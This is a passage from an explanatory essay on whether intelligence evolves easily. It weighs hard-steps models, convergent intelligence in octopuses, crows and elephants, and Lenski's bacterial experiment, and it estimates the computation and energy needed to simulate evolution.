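Statisticians often call odds above 10 to 1 strong evidence, and only the newest date gives odds that high. With that date, the odds are at least 11 to 1 for any estimate of Earth's remaining lifetime. Kipping warns that the date of the last common ancestor comes from recent work that may not survive scrutiny, and that planets with Earth's conditions could be very rare.

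Another reservation about his model is that it gives the whole path from life to intelligence a single rate. If that path contained several hard steps, an early start would be weaker evidence that life begins easily, because life would tend to start even earlier on planets where intelligence evolves. With two hard steps in total, including the origin of life, about 7% of those planets would have life within 200 million years, and with seven, about 23% would.

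Still, the result is useful to anyone running a simulation. If life starts quickly, a simulation that begins with a lifeless planet has to cover only a little more time than one that begins with a first cell. The result doesn't show how often that cell's descendants become intelligent.

### The late arrival of intelligence

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to the whole sequence of four transitions: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction and intelligence. They gave each expected waiting time a log-uniform prior, from about the length of one bacterial cell division to 10^10 billion years. To allow for the selection effect, they divided the probability of Earth's dates by the probability that all the transitions finish in time.

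The table shows how much credence the model gives to two ranges for the chance of finishing every transition while Earth is habitable.

| Transitions | Chance above 1%: before → after | Chance above 10^-12: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 6% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% |

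The dates almost rule out fast transitions. If a step took a billion years on Earth, its expected wait is very unlikely to be only 100 million years. But expected waits of a trillion years and a billion billion years fit the dates equally well, for the same reason that the four-dial and five-dial locks took equally long. The probability taken from the fast values is therefore spread over all the slow values that the prior allows.

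The estimated rarity of intelligence depends on the longest waiting time the prior allows. For the model with life, eukaryotes and intelligence, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to cap each waiting time at 40 billion years to give even 10% credence to a success rate above one in ten. They think such a low cap is unreasonable, because a transition might need many neutral changes to occur in exactly the right combination, and each additional two-way change doubles the expected wait. This is a good reason to take long waits seriously, but it isn't evidence that Earth's transitions needed such combinations. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also admit that their own cap is arbitrary.

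Better dates for evolutionary transitions would not help much. Even finding eukaryotes from 3 billion years ago would not rule out a wait of more than a trillion years. Evidence that a transition happened twice would rule it out, so traits that evolved repeatedly are more informative than any date. Under a different anthropic rule, SIA, the same model gives more weight to fast transitions that reliably lead to intelligence.

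The model assumes that each transition has the same chance in every year, whatever the state of the planet. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) relax this assumption in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. If disasters can wipe out a fragile stage, the surviving lineages will tend to be those that left it quickly, so a short gap in the record doesn't prove that the next step was easy.

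### Environmental windows in place of hard steps

Mills and colleagues reject Carter's assumption that nothing delayed human evolution. They propose that there were no hard steps, and that each major innovation followed fairly soon after Earth's surface could support it. On this view, humans appeared late because Earth could not support human life until late in its history.

They test the idea on the five hard steps that other researchers propose most often.

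| Candidate hard step | What may have delayed it |
|---|---|
| Origin of life | Earth lacked oceans or suffered sterilising impacts until some time between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | The sea may have been above 70°C, about the limit for modern cyanobacteria |
| Eukaryotic cells | They probably needed 0.001–0.4% of today's oxygen level, available since about 2.2 billion years ago |
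| Animals with many cells | They needed perhaps 0.1–1% of today's level; the date is disputed |
| *Homo sapiens* | Permanent human settlement needs 53–59% of today's level, reliably available for only about 400 million years |

The case is strongest for humans, who could not have breathed the air during the first 91% of Earth's history. It is weakest for photosynthesis, because many climate modellers think the early sea was between 0 and 40°C. If they are right, the delay would need to be explained by some other condition, such as the area of dry land.

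Earth's oxygen came from photosynthesis, so biology partly determined the timing. Some models suggest that once photosynthesis existed, the rise to modern oxygen levels was only a matter of time. If so, the biological and planetary timescales would not be independent in the way Carter assumed.

Supporters of hard steps point out that each of the five candidates seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two explanations besides improbability. One is that the step happened several times but the evidence has disappeared. Biologists long believed that the ancestors of chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, had entered a host cell only once. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had acquired its own version between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out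 a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

The other explanation is that the first success prevented a second. The earliest cyanobacteria may have outcompeted any later organism that began to release oxygen. In other cases, organisms changed the environment so much that the same step could not happen again, as when oxygen destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

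Both explanations are plausible, but they show only that a unique event was not necessarily improbable. It is hard to confirm that evidence has been lost, and a trait that blocks its rivals could still have been very hard to evolve.

Mills and colleagues do not claim that they have refuted the hard-steps model or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. They don't know how typical Earth's starting conditions are, and they accept that a planet's size or composition could be a try-once step. If the rise of oxygen was itself improbable, a version of the hard-steps model would still hold, with geological steps instead of biological ones.

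Researchers have proposed checking whether the supposedly unique innovations really were unique, and comparing the conditions each one needed with reconstructions of the ancient environment. Telescopes could provide another test by examining the atmospheres of rocky planets around other stars. If the origin of life is hard, signs of life will be rare. If life starts easily but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many planets will have atmospheres like the early Earth's, and few will have oxygen. If nothing is hard, all the stages of Earth's atmosphere will be common, and a planet's age may determine which one we see. In that case, signs of technology should also be common on planets that are old enough.

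### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a blog post updated in February 2025. He grants that any single innovation might have waited for the right environment, but objects that this doesn't explain the overall pattern. The major innovations are spaced roughly evenly through Earth's history, and the gaps are about as long as the time that remains. Hard steps predict both facts. Without them, he says, the match with the remaining time looks like a remarkable coincidence.

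The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems. Random points on a line tend to be unevenly spaced, and Hanson's own calculations give the gaps between hard steps a standard deviation of at least 76% of their mean. Mills and colleagues report an average gap of 0.84 billion years for the five candidates, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion, which is less than half the mean. Earth's record is therefore more regular than hard steps would usually produce. Researchers have also used even spacing as a criterion for choosing candidates, which helps to create the pattern. The time remaining is better evidence because it was not selected in this way.

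Hanson's other objection is that Mills and colleagues don't explore what stops civilisations from expanding visibly if many old planets have them. This is a gap in their account, but it concerns what happens after intelligence evolves, so it doesn't affect p.

Hanson also notes that the two models can be combined. If some of Earth's history was spent waiting for the right conditions, Carter's formula still applies to the rest. Suppose the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in 1.1 billion years, so that we arrived 27% of the way through it. With one hard step inside the window, 27% of successful planets would be at least that early, but with four, only 0.5% would. The late rise of oxygen therefore makes several recent hard steps unlikely.

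Intelligence could still be very unlikely even if the last evolutionary transitions only became possible late in Earth's history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ran a version of their model in which the last two transitions were impossible until 800 and 340 million years ago. Fast rates became more probable, but over 60% of the credence still went to a chance of intelligence below 1 in 10^12. With a different prior, the same dates could support an easy final step that takes 400 million years on average and would succeed on 98% of planets that offered the full window.

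If any hard steps remain after the air becomes breathable, the simulation needs either a planet that stays habitable for longer or many planets. Otherwise, a single planet could be enough, provided the program reproduces the chemistry that filled the air with oxygen.

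## What repeated evolution adds

Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they could have existed even if every animal outside their line of descent had stayed as simple as a worm. So if intelligence evolved in several separate lineages, the selection objection applies only to the one that led to the observers.

In Shulman and Bostrom's example, humans could have existed without bats, so finding echolocation on Earth favours the view that echolocation is common over the view that it is rare by 100 to 1. Intelligent animals provide the same kind of evidence if their intelligence evolved separately from ours. Chimpanzees don't provide it, because they and humans inherited much of their intelligence from a shared ancestor. The evidence matters most to people who use SSA, because SIA already favours easy evolution without it.

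The strength of the evidence depends on the number of separate cases. Suppose that advanced animal intelligence evolves at random on Earth-like planets, outside the observers' own ancestry, and that we don't know how many times it does so on average.

| Average number of separate origins per planet | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 58% |
| 1 | 63% | 8% |
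| 0.1 | 10% | 0.015% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.000017% |

One separate origin favours an average of 1 over an average of 0.01 by about 64 to 1. Three favour it by nearly 500,000 to 1, but only if they are independent.

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) warn in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that lists of convergent traits usually omit the lineages that could have evolved a trait but didn't. Sabre teeth, for example, evolved at least five times among mammals, but nobody knows how many other lineages faced the same conditions and never grew them. Without that number, we can't estimate the chance per lineage. Someone simulating a whole planet doesn't need it, because the average number of times a trait evolves per planet already reflects how many lineages a planet has.

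### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Shulman and Bostrom rely mainly on three groups of animals.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Signs of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, passing on ways of using them, deceiving rivals to protect hidden food |
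| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognising themselves in a mirror |

Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. One review of research on elephants suggests that they are comparable to the non-human great apes.

The octopus is the most valuable case because its lineage separated from ours so long ago. Our last common ancestor, from which earthworms also descend, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, which *Embryonic development of a centralised brain in coleoid cephalopods* compares to the number in a ferret's brain. A bee has about one million. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, octopuses and their relatives have larger nervous systems for their body weight than fish and reptiles,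 but smaller ones than birds and mammals.

*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* adds problem-solving, navigation and play to the list of octopus abilities. It describes intelligence in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, as having evolved independently of the vertebrates, and as unusual because these animals live short and largely solitary lives. Many explanations of intelligence in apes and dolphins start from their complicated societies, so the octopus suggests that intelligence can evolve by more than one route.

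Researchers are still unsure how clever octopuses are. The *NSF Workshop Report* on measuring intelligent behaviour in animals explains that octopuses are hard to watch in the wild, that bare laboratory tanks may make their behaviour less flexible, and that tests designed for land vertebrates are hard to adapt for them. Researchers have only recently found a way to record brain activity in a freely moving octopus, partly because octopuses tamper with the equipment.

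These animals are evidence against the view that intelligence is hard to evolve because of an obstacle between the first simple nervous systems and the brains of crows. Suppose someone gives 40% credence to the view that human-level intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, split equally between an obstacle in that stretch and obstacles elsewhere. If the animals rule out an obstacle in that stretch, 20% remains against the 60% for easy evolution, and the credence in extreme difficulty falls to 25%. Discovering more clever species can't lower it any further.

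### Luck that all these animals share

Octopuses, crows, elephants and humans inherited the same early nervous system. If that system took extraordinary luck to evolve, every species that inherited it benefited from the same luck, so we can't detect that luck by counting how many clever species evolved later.

Eyes illustrate the problem. They evolved in many lineages, and human, octopus and fruit fly eyes differ greatly in structure. But all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, such as PAX6. The common ancestor of these animals already had both. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure genetic or physiological feature of this wormlike ancestor could likewise have been essential for intelligence and very unlikely to evolve.

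They also describe how a planet could get stuck with simple animals. The first kind of nervous system to appear may fill all the available niches and prevent any other kind from evolving. Suppose nervous systems appear quickly on most planets with life, but only one in a million can develop into a large brain. Nearly all these planets would then have only simple animals forever. Every observer would live on one of the exceptions and might well find other clever animals there that had inherited the same kind of nervous system.

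Shulman and Bostrom treated nervous systems as having evolved only once on Earth. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, comb jellies, a group of soft-bodied sea animals, probably evolved theirs independently. Their nervous system is a continuous mesh, whereas other animals have separate neurons that communicate across small gaps. A second origin would make it much less plausible that nervous systems of any kind are extremely rare. It would be weaker evidence that expandable nervous systems are common, because the comb jelly's simple net never became a brain.

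The same paper suggests that a centralised nervous system first arose in the ancestor we share with worms and cephalopods. If so, octopuses and humans may have inherited the same basic plan for a nervous system, even though their large brains evolved separately.

Animals on one planet also share its geology, its star and its position in the Solar System. Suppose that one suitable planet in a thousand has conditions in which clever animals evolve easily, and that they never evolve on the rest. All observers would live on the favourable planets, and most would have several clever species around them. A simulator who started with a random suitable planet, rather than a careful copy of the young Earth, would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting clever animals.

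Lineages can share luck even after they have separated. The asteroid that struck Earth 66 million years ago killed off all the dinosaurs except birds. If large-brained birds and mammals could evolve only after such a disaster, then crows, elephants and humans all depended on the same impact, even though their ancestors had been separate for tens of millions of years before it. Octopuses are a better test here too, since there is less reason to think dinosaurs held them back.

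### Brains that may not scale up

Even if an animal's intelligence evolved independently, it may not be a kind that could develop into human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with a chess program, which can beat any human at chess but can't easily be adapted to do anything else. An octopus or a crow may use methods that work well for finding food and avoiding predators but that no series of small improvements would turn into abstract reasoning. In that case, how easily its brain evolved is little evidence of how easily human-level intelligence evolves.

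An octopus's nervous system is very different from a human's, with a central brain between the eyes, a nerve cord in each arm and further clusters of neurons in the body. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* warns against assuming that such an animal has less of the same kind of intelligence humans have. An animal's body determines how it explores the world, and therefore what it can know and how it knows it. On this view, two animals that solve the same puzzle may have little in common mentally.

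This objection weakens the octopus case more than the other two. Elephants are mammals like us, so their brains are more likely to have whatever makes ours expandable, but they also share more of the luck in our ancestry. The intelligence of animals more like us is therefore more relevant evidence, but less independent.

### The missing second human-level species

No species outside our lineage has reached human-level intelligence. If crows and elephants are already close, it may seem that one of them should have reached it too.

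Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first intelligent species on a planet may prevent a second. Humans have caused mass extinctions, are the only surviving members of their branch of the apes, and are the dominant tool users. If this is typical, most evolved civilisations will find no equals on their planet even where intelligence evolves easily. The reply would fail if most intelligent species couldn't build technology, since they would then pose little threat to their rivals. But octopuses, crows and elephants can all handle tools, and of the clever animals Shulman and Bostrom consider, only whales and dolphins may lack the means to do so.

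Another, simpler explanation is that the first species to ask the question can't find an earlier one, and it asks soon after it evolves. If a planet with animals like crows and elephants produces a human-level species once every 50 million years on average, the chance of a second one appearing within a million years of the first is only 2%, even if the first does nothing to prevent it.

So the lack of a second intelligent species is weak evidence that the last step is hard, and we still have no evidence that it is easy. For someone running a simulation, one intelligent species on a planet is enough for success, so it matters little whether the first species prevents a second from evolving.

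### Replaying life's tape

In his book *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some point in the distant past, erasing everything that followed and letting it run again. He thought the outcome would be completely different each time, because evolution depends on a long chain of accidents. Even with a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again."

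Blount and colleagues point out that Gould described the experiment in two ways. In one, life starts again from exactly the same conditions, and in the other, someone makes a tiny change at the beginning. Under deterministic laws, the first version would repeat the original history exactly, while the second would be a new run.

Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from convergent evolution. He thinks many evolutionary routes lead to the same few outcomes because only a limited number of designs work well. In *Evolution* (2010), he extends the argument to microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved rotary motors to drive the filaments they swim with, and members of both adapted to extreme heat and salt.

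Blount and colleagues reply with the example of New Zealand, which had no native land mammals except bats. Its wildlife, including kiwis, giant flightless moas and carnivorous parrots, bore little resemblance to that of any other ecosystem. They also list species with no close counterpart elsewhere, including elephants, octopuses and humans. The same animals are used as examples of convergence, and both descriptions can be correct. An octopus has a unique body and way of life, but it uses tools and solves problems as some mammals and birds do.

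The disagreement between Gould and Conway Morris therefore matters less to a simulator than it appears. If the only intelligent beings in a new run descended from something like an octopus, Gould would be right that humans would not evolve again, but the simulation would still have produced intelligence.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists now perform a small-scale version of Gould's experiment with microbes, though he thought nobody could perform it. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day, his laboratory transfers 1% of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Every 500 generations, the laboratory also freezes a sample that researchers can later revive. The populations have now passed 70,000 generations, according to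 *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*. They are in effect 12 runs of evolution with the same environment and almost the same starting state but different mutations.

In many respects, the runs gave the same result. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that after 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70% fitter than its ancestor, while two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few percent. All 12 populations evolved larger cells and lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose.

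By generation 31,500, some bacteria in one of the 12 populations could feed on citrate when oxygen was present, which *E. coli* normally can't do. The other 11 populations have not evolved this ability, although the liquid contains about 12 times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. In the citrate-eating bacteria, a stretch of DNA had been copied, which put an unused gene for taking in citrate under the control of a switch that works in oxygen.

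The change might have required a single extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that this population happened to have. To test these explanations, Blount, Borland and Lenski revived frozen samples from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again (*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, 2008). *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) gives the results of three experiments.

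| Experiment | Replays | New citrate users | Starting generations of the successful replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 4 | 30,500 to 32,500 |
| Second | 340 | 5 | 32,000 and 32,500 |
| Third | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 to 32,000 |

The first experiment repeated the original conditions for up to 3,700 generations. In the other two, the researchers spread large numbers of bacteria on plates of citrate and waited for 59 or 45 days. Across the three experiments, none of the 852 replays that started before generation 20,000 succeeded, while 17 of the 2,360 that started later did (0.7%). The third experiment alone would not be convincing, since chance would produce a pattern at least as strong about 8% of the time. For the three together, that probability is below 0.01%.

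The earlier mutations therefore mattered, but they did not make gaining the ability likely. Blount estimated that even the prepared bacteria gained it less than once per trillion cell divisions, about a thousandth of the typical mutation rate for one letter of DNA.

Later work found that the order of events also mattered. According to a review by Blount and colleagues, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traced the benefit of the new ability through the population's history. The ability would have helped the original bacteria slightly, but mutations that improved growth on glucose helped far more and would have crowded it out. For a time, those mutations even made using citrate harmful. Using citrate became beneficial again only after further changes, when competition from other mutations had weakened.

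Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute that the case shows how much evolution depends on accidents. Other researchers have obtained more citrate users, although Blount and colleagues note that this took prolonged, intense and focused selection. The trait may therefore be rare partly because the daily routine in Lenski's laboratory gives a slow-growing mutant little time to establish itself. If so, the same starting organisms in a simulation could also evolve a trait often in one environment and almost never in another.

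Every population improved an existing ability, but only one of the twelve gained a new ability that needed several preparatory changes. The evolution of intelligence could resemble either. The octopuses and crows suggest that once a simple brain exists, evolving a larger one is more like the first. The 1 in 12 rate can't be used as the chance of intelligence evolving, because the experiment covered too few generations. Thirty thousand generations take about 15 years for these bacteria and would take 30,000 years for an animal that breeds once a year, which is very little time for a brain to evolve.

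Blount and colleagues also surveyed 51 replay studies of various organisms. Populations with a recent common ancestor usually adapted in similar ways, but this became less likely the longer they had been diverging and the more their past environments differed. Closely related species in nature likewise converge more often than distant ones. All the repeated evolution biologists have observed happened within one family tree, whereas organisms in a simulation that begins with a lifeless planet would share no ancestors with anything on Earth. Convergence on Earth may therefore overstate how often fresh runs would produce similar results.

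### How much of the path to intelligence has a second example

The animals provide good evidence about only one stretch of the path from a lifeless planet to human-level intelligence.

| Stretch of the path | Separate cases on Earth |
|---|---|
| Lifeless chemistry to complex cells | No confirmed second case |
| Complex cells to a first nervous system | Probably two, counting comb jellies |
| Simple nervous system to the intelligence of octopuses, crows or elephants | Several |
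| That level to human-level intelligence | One, our own |

Shulman gives three readings of the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a wormlike ancestor. There may be a hard step between clever animals and humans. Or the ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend, and we descend from it because other designs never produced observers. The existence of clever animals is equally compatible with all three.

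The online essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* defends a version of the second. It divides human intelligence into an easy part, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard part, which appeared through one stroke of luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. Selection then quickly adapted the easy part to work with the hard part. A commenter objected that chimpanzees already show self-awareness and problem-solving, so the lucky step should have come earlier. The essay argues for a hard part by analogy with difficult problems in computer science rather than from biology, so it does more to show how such a step could have escaped notice than to show that one happened.

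The timing of evolution limits this possibility but doesn't rule it out. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the hard-steps model that at most one such step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But one is enough to make human-level intelligence extremely rare. Someone who started a simulation with the wormlike ancestor in a faithful copy of Earth's ancient seas would have good reason to expect clever animals to evolve, but much less reason to expect human-level intelligence.

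## What a simulation can leave out, and what it costs

Our existence shows that intelligence can evolve under the conditions that produced us, in all their physical detail. Some of those details were essential and many probably weren't, but nobody knows which. A coarse-grained simulation that leaves out an essential detail will fail to evolve intelligence, however often intelligence evolves on real planets.

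The physics of a simulated world can be wrong in many ways as long as intelligence can still evolve, because the simulated creatures never have to live in our world. Robots designed in simulation do have to work here, and roboticists call the resulting problem the reality gap. As Winfield explains in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence, the singularity*, robots that work perfectly well in a simulated world often work badly once built, especially if their designs evolved in the simulation. He adds that each extra 1% of fidelity takes far more than 1% more resources.

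### Five ways an approximation can fail

**Coarse chemistry.** A program might track a few hundred kinds of molecule and ignore the rest. If the first self-copying molecule depended on one of the missing kinds, simple organic compounds would build up to steady levels but life would never begin. The run would look the same if the chemistry were accurate but life began on only one planet in a billion. To test the chemistry, the programmer could add a working cell by hand. The chemistry is too coarse if the cell dies where a real one would thrive. If it thrives, the chemistry can support life but may still offer no route to it.

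A simulation that tracks population averages instead of individual organisms can leave out the role of chance in rare events. If a useful mutation appears in one organism in a trillion, a program that stores mutants as a fraction of the population and rounds fractions below a billionth down to zero will never produce it. If the program keeps the fraction, a population of a million starts with a millionth of a mutant, which begins to multiply at once, while a real population would have to wait for a whole mutant to appear. Both errors make repeated runs too similar. In Lenski's experiment, one of 12 populations of bacteria gained the ability to feed on citrate. If a program repeated that experiment hundreds of times and every population gained the ability on the same day, it would have left out the chance involved.

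**A fixed environment.** Photosynthesis filled the real atmosphere with oxygen, and Mills and colleagues argue that humans could not have appeared until it did. If a program holds the early atmosphere constant, microbes may flourish for billions of simulated years while nothing large evolves. Starting with modern air doesn't solve the problem, because oxygen destroys the chemical conditions in which life began. Other species are also part of the environment. If a species' predators and prey never change, it adapts to them and then faces little pressure to change further, so new traits appear quickly at first and then almost stop appearing. A programmer can test for this fault by raising the oxygen level by hand, or letting the predators evolve, and checking whether new traits start to appear again.

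A simulation may have too few organisms. Shulman and Bostrom cite a count of 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar microbes alive today. Suppose evolution needs a change that happens once in 10^20 births. Among 5 × 10^30 microbes, it happens 50 billion times in every generation. Among a trillion simulated microbes, it happens about once in 100 million generations. Small populations are also more likely to lose slightly helpful mutations by chance. The programmer can check whether the population is too small by running the simulation with several population sizes. If new traits still appear much faster in the largest population than in the others, even that one may be too small.

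Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* describes the idea that a simulation would create its inhabitants' perceptions on demand, much as a video game draws only the parts of a scene that the player can see. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (Kipping, 2020) adds that such a program wouldn't need to emulate quantum systems, only what observers see of them. This might work for a world that already has people in it, but it can't work for evolving them, because the young Earth had no observers. The program would never compute the molecules that became the first cell, and the planet would stay lifeless. The programmer could compute detail wherever life might begin, but would have to know where that was.

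*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) proposes that if intelligent life emerges with statistical significance over many simulation runs, life in our universe is no coincidence. The inference is fair if the programmers haven't made the simulated world more favourable to intelligent life than ours.

A series of failures is harder to interpret. Suppose someone thinks that p is equally likely to be one half or one in a million, and that the simulation is equally likely to be good enough or to lack something essential. If 20 runs of one planet each all fail, the failures almost rule out the combination of a high p and a good simulation, but the other three combinations remain equally likely. The probability that p is low rises from 50% to 67%, and so does the probability that the simulation lacks something essential.

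### A world designed for intelligence

Leaving things out could also make a simulation more efficient at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom argue that natural selection was an inefficient way to produce intelligence because it wasn't directed toward that goal. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often didn't favor greater intelligence. In very dangerous places, animals died before they could benefit from what they had learned. Much of selection was for success in other contests, such as the endless race between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring.

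An engineer could avoid much of this waste. Simulated animals could live in a safer world and face intelligence tests that gradually get harder, and the engineer could step in when a population got stuck. Shulman and Bostrom think this could plausibly reduce the computation needed for the search by many orders of magnitude, but they can't say whether by 5, 10 or 25.

They are persuasive about the waste. It is harder to believe that anyone could write the series of tests yet, since nobody knows the order in which abilities have to appear on the way from a worm to a human. Earth's environment is the only one known to have produced human-level intelligence. An engineer could use it without simulating it by giving the evolving programs robot bodies, but the real world can't be sped up. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important evolutionary developments this way might take millions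 of years.

### The cost of simulating brains

To estimate how much computation it would take to repeat evolution, Shulman and Bostrom counted only nervous systems. They multiplied 10^19 insects by the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly to get 10^24 neurons, then multiplied by ten to account for all other animals. All the humans alive before agriculture had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them, so they hardly affect the total.

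The simulation has to cover a billion years of evolution in one year, so it must run a billion times faster than real time. With 10^25 neurons, it must simulate 10^34 neuron-seconds of activity for each second of computing. The computing power required then depends on how detailed each simulated neuron must be.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per simulated second | Operations per second for the whole run |
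|---|---|---|
| One that treats neurons in groups | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Realistic, with many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44. Their figures support the upper end but not the lower, because a total of 10^31 would allow only a thousandth of an operation per neuron per second. The least computationally demanding model they mention gives about 10^34.

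When the paper was written, the fastest computer was Japan's K computer, which performed 10^16 operations per second. The leading supercomputers of 2026 exceed 10^18, and the largest AI data centres may reach roughly 10^21 with less precise arithmetic. Even at that speed, the least demanding version of the run would take 10 trillion years, about 700 times the age of the universe. A designed environment would have to cut the computation by 13 orders of magnitude for the run to take one year. If it cut the computation by 25 orders, an ordinary laptop would be enough, so the uncertainty about the size of the reduction matters more than any likely improvement in computers.

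In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts progress in AI, used a similar estimate of about 10^41 operations in total as a rough upper limit on the computation needed to create human-level machine intelligence. The version in the table that needs the least computation uses 3 × 10^41 operations over its year.

These figures cover a single planet. If evolution succeeds on only a fraction p of planets, a simulator that starts with lifeless planets needs 1/p attempts on average, which multiplies the required computation by 1/p. If p is one in a million, 10^34 operations per second becomes 10^40, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes three times that. Under Hard Intelligence, p is so small that no conceivable computer would be enough.

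Shulman and Bostrom's simulation run starts with nervous systems already in place, so its multiplier may be far smaller than 1/p. The multiplier is also accurate only if a failed run takes as much computation as a successful one. A simulator who could recognise failures early would need less computation.

Winfield estimated the energy instead. He thought simulating and testing one creature with a brain as complex as ours would take about 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). He multiplied this by a million to allow for population size, generations, competing species and failed attempts, which gave 100,000 exajoules, or roughly 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate.

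Winfield calls the factor of a million very optimistic, and it is probably much too small, since a million creatures is fewer than the ants in one or two large colonies. Current AI chips perform around 10^12 operations per joule. At that efficiency, the run in the table that needs the least energy would use about 3 × 10^11 exajoules, three million times his figure. For comparison, he estimates that 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules of sunlight have been available to life over its whole history.

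### The cost of simulating matter

A simulation that copies physics in full detail takes vastly more computation. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. He counted each change from one distinguishable quantum state to another as an operation. Under quantum mechanics, the available energy limits how fast these changes can happen.

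A computer that reproduced everything in our universe would have to be at least as powerful as the universe. Aaronson, in *Does it come with a 14-Gyr warranty?*, says it would probably need significantly more than the roughly 10^122 qubits that our region of the universe can hold. He thinks the simulators' universe could have the same laws of physics as ours, but constants such as the strength of gravity would have to differ for it to hold a larger computer.

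Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated the energy a simulation would require. He multiplied the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold by the least energy needed to erase one bit at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space today.

| Simulation | Smallest detail | Information | Minimum energy |
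|---|---|---|---|
| Observable universe | 10^-35 metres | 3.5 × 10^124 bits | 9 × 10^101 joules |
| Earth in full detail | 10^-35 metres | 10^75 bits | 2.5 × 10^52 joules |
| Earth in less detail | 10^-23 metres | 1.7 × 10^51 bits | 4 × 10^28 joules |

Simulating the observable universe would take about 3 × 10^30 times all the energy it contains. Simulating Earth in full detail would take roughly as much energy as converting all the mass of a cluster of several hundred thousand stars into energy, and about the same again for every step forward in time. The less detailed version of Earth would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes.

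Speed is the obstacle for that last version. Vazza chose its resolution so that the simulation would agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos, particles that pass right through the planet. To follow them, the program has to advance in steps of about 4 × 10^-32 seconds. Vazza imagined running it on a microscopic black hole, in theory the fastest computer possible for its mass. One simulated second would still take between 1.3 million and 100 million years. (His paper gives 14 million years for the faster case, but its figure of 4.2 × 10^13 seconds is 1.3 million years.)

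The neutrinos matter if the simulation has to match what today's physicists observe, but evolution probably doesn't depend on them. Vazza notes that 10^-23 metres seems safely smaller than anything relevant to biology, and an atom is about 10 trillion times larger.

Simulating atoms would take much less computation. Earth has about 10^50 of them, and programs that simulate molecules typically advance in steps of around 10^-15 seconds. At 100 operations per atom per step, one simulated second takes 10^67 operations. Vazza's black hole performs between 10^67 and 10^69 operations per second, so it could simulate four billion years of history in between 40 million and 3 billion years. Simulating only the oceans would be about a thousand times faster. This is a crude estimate that leaves out most quantum effects, and nobody knows how to build such a computer. But it shows that most of the computation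 in Vazza's third case goes toward matching the results of physics experiments, not toward anything organisms are known to need.

His energy figures are also based on the maximum information that a region could hold, although describing what is actually there may take less. In earlier work, he found that around 10^17 bits could describe how the large-scale pattern of galaxies evolves, but he doubts that an error-free simulation at every scale could save many orders of magnitude. The figures also assume that the computer erases information as it works. Computers can in principle avoid this for some operations, but he argues that others, including error correction, require erasure.

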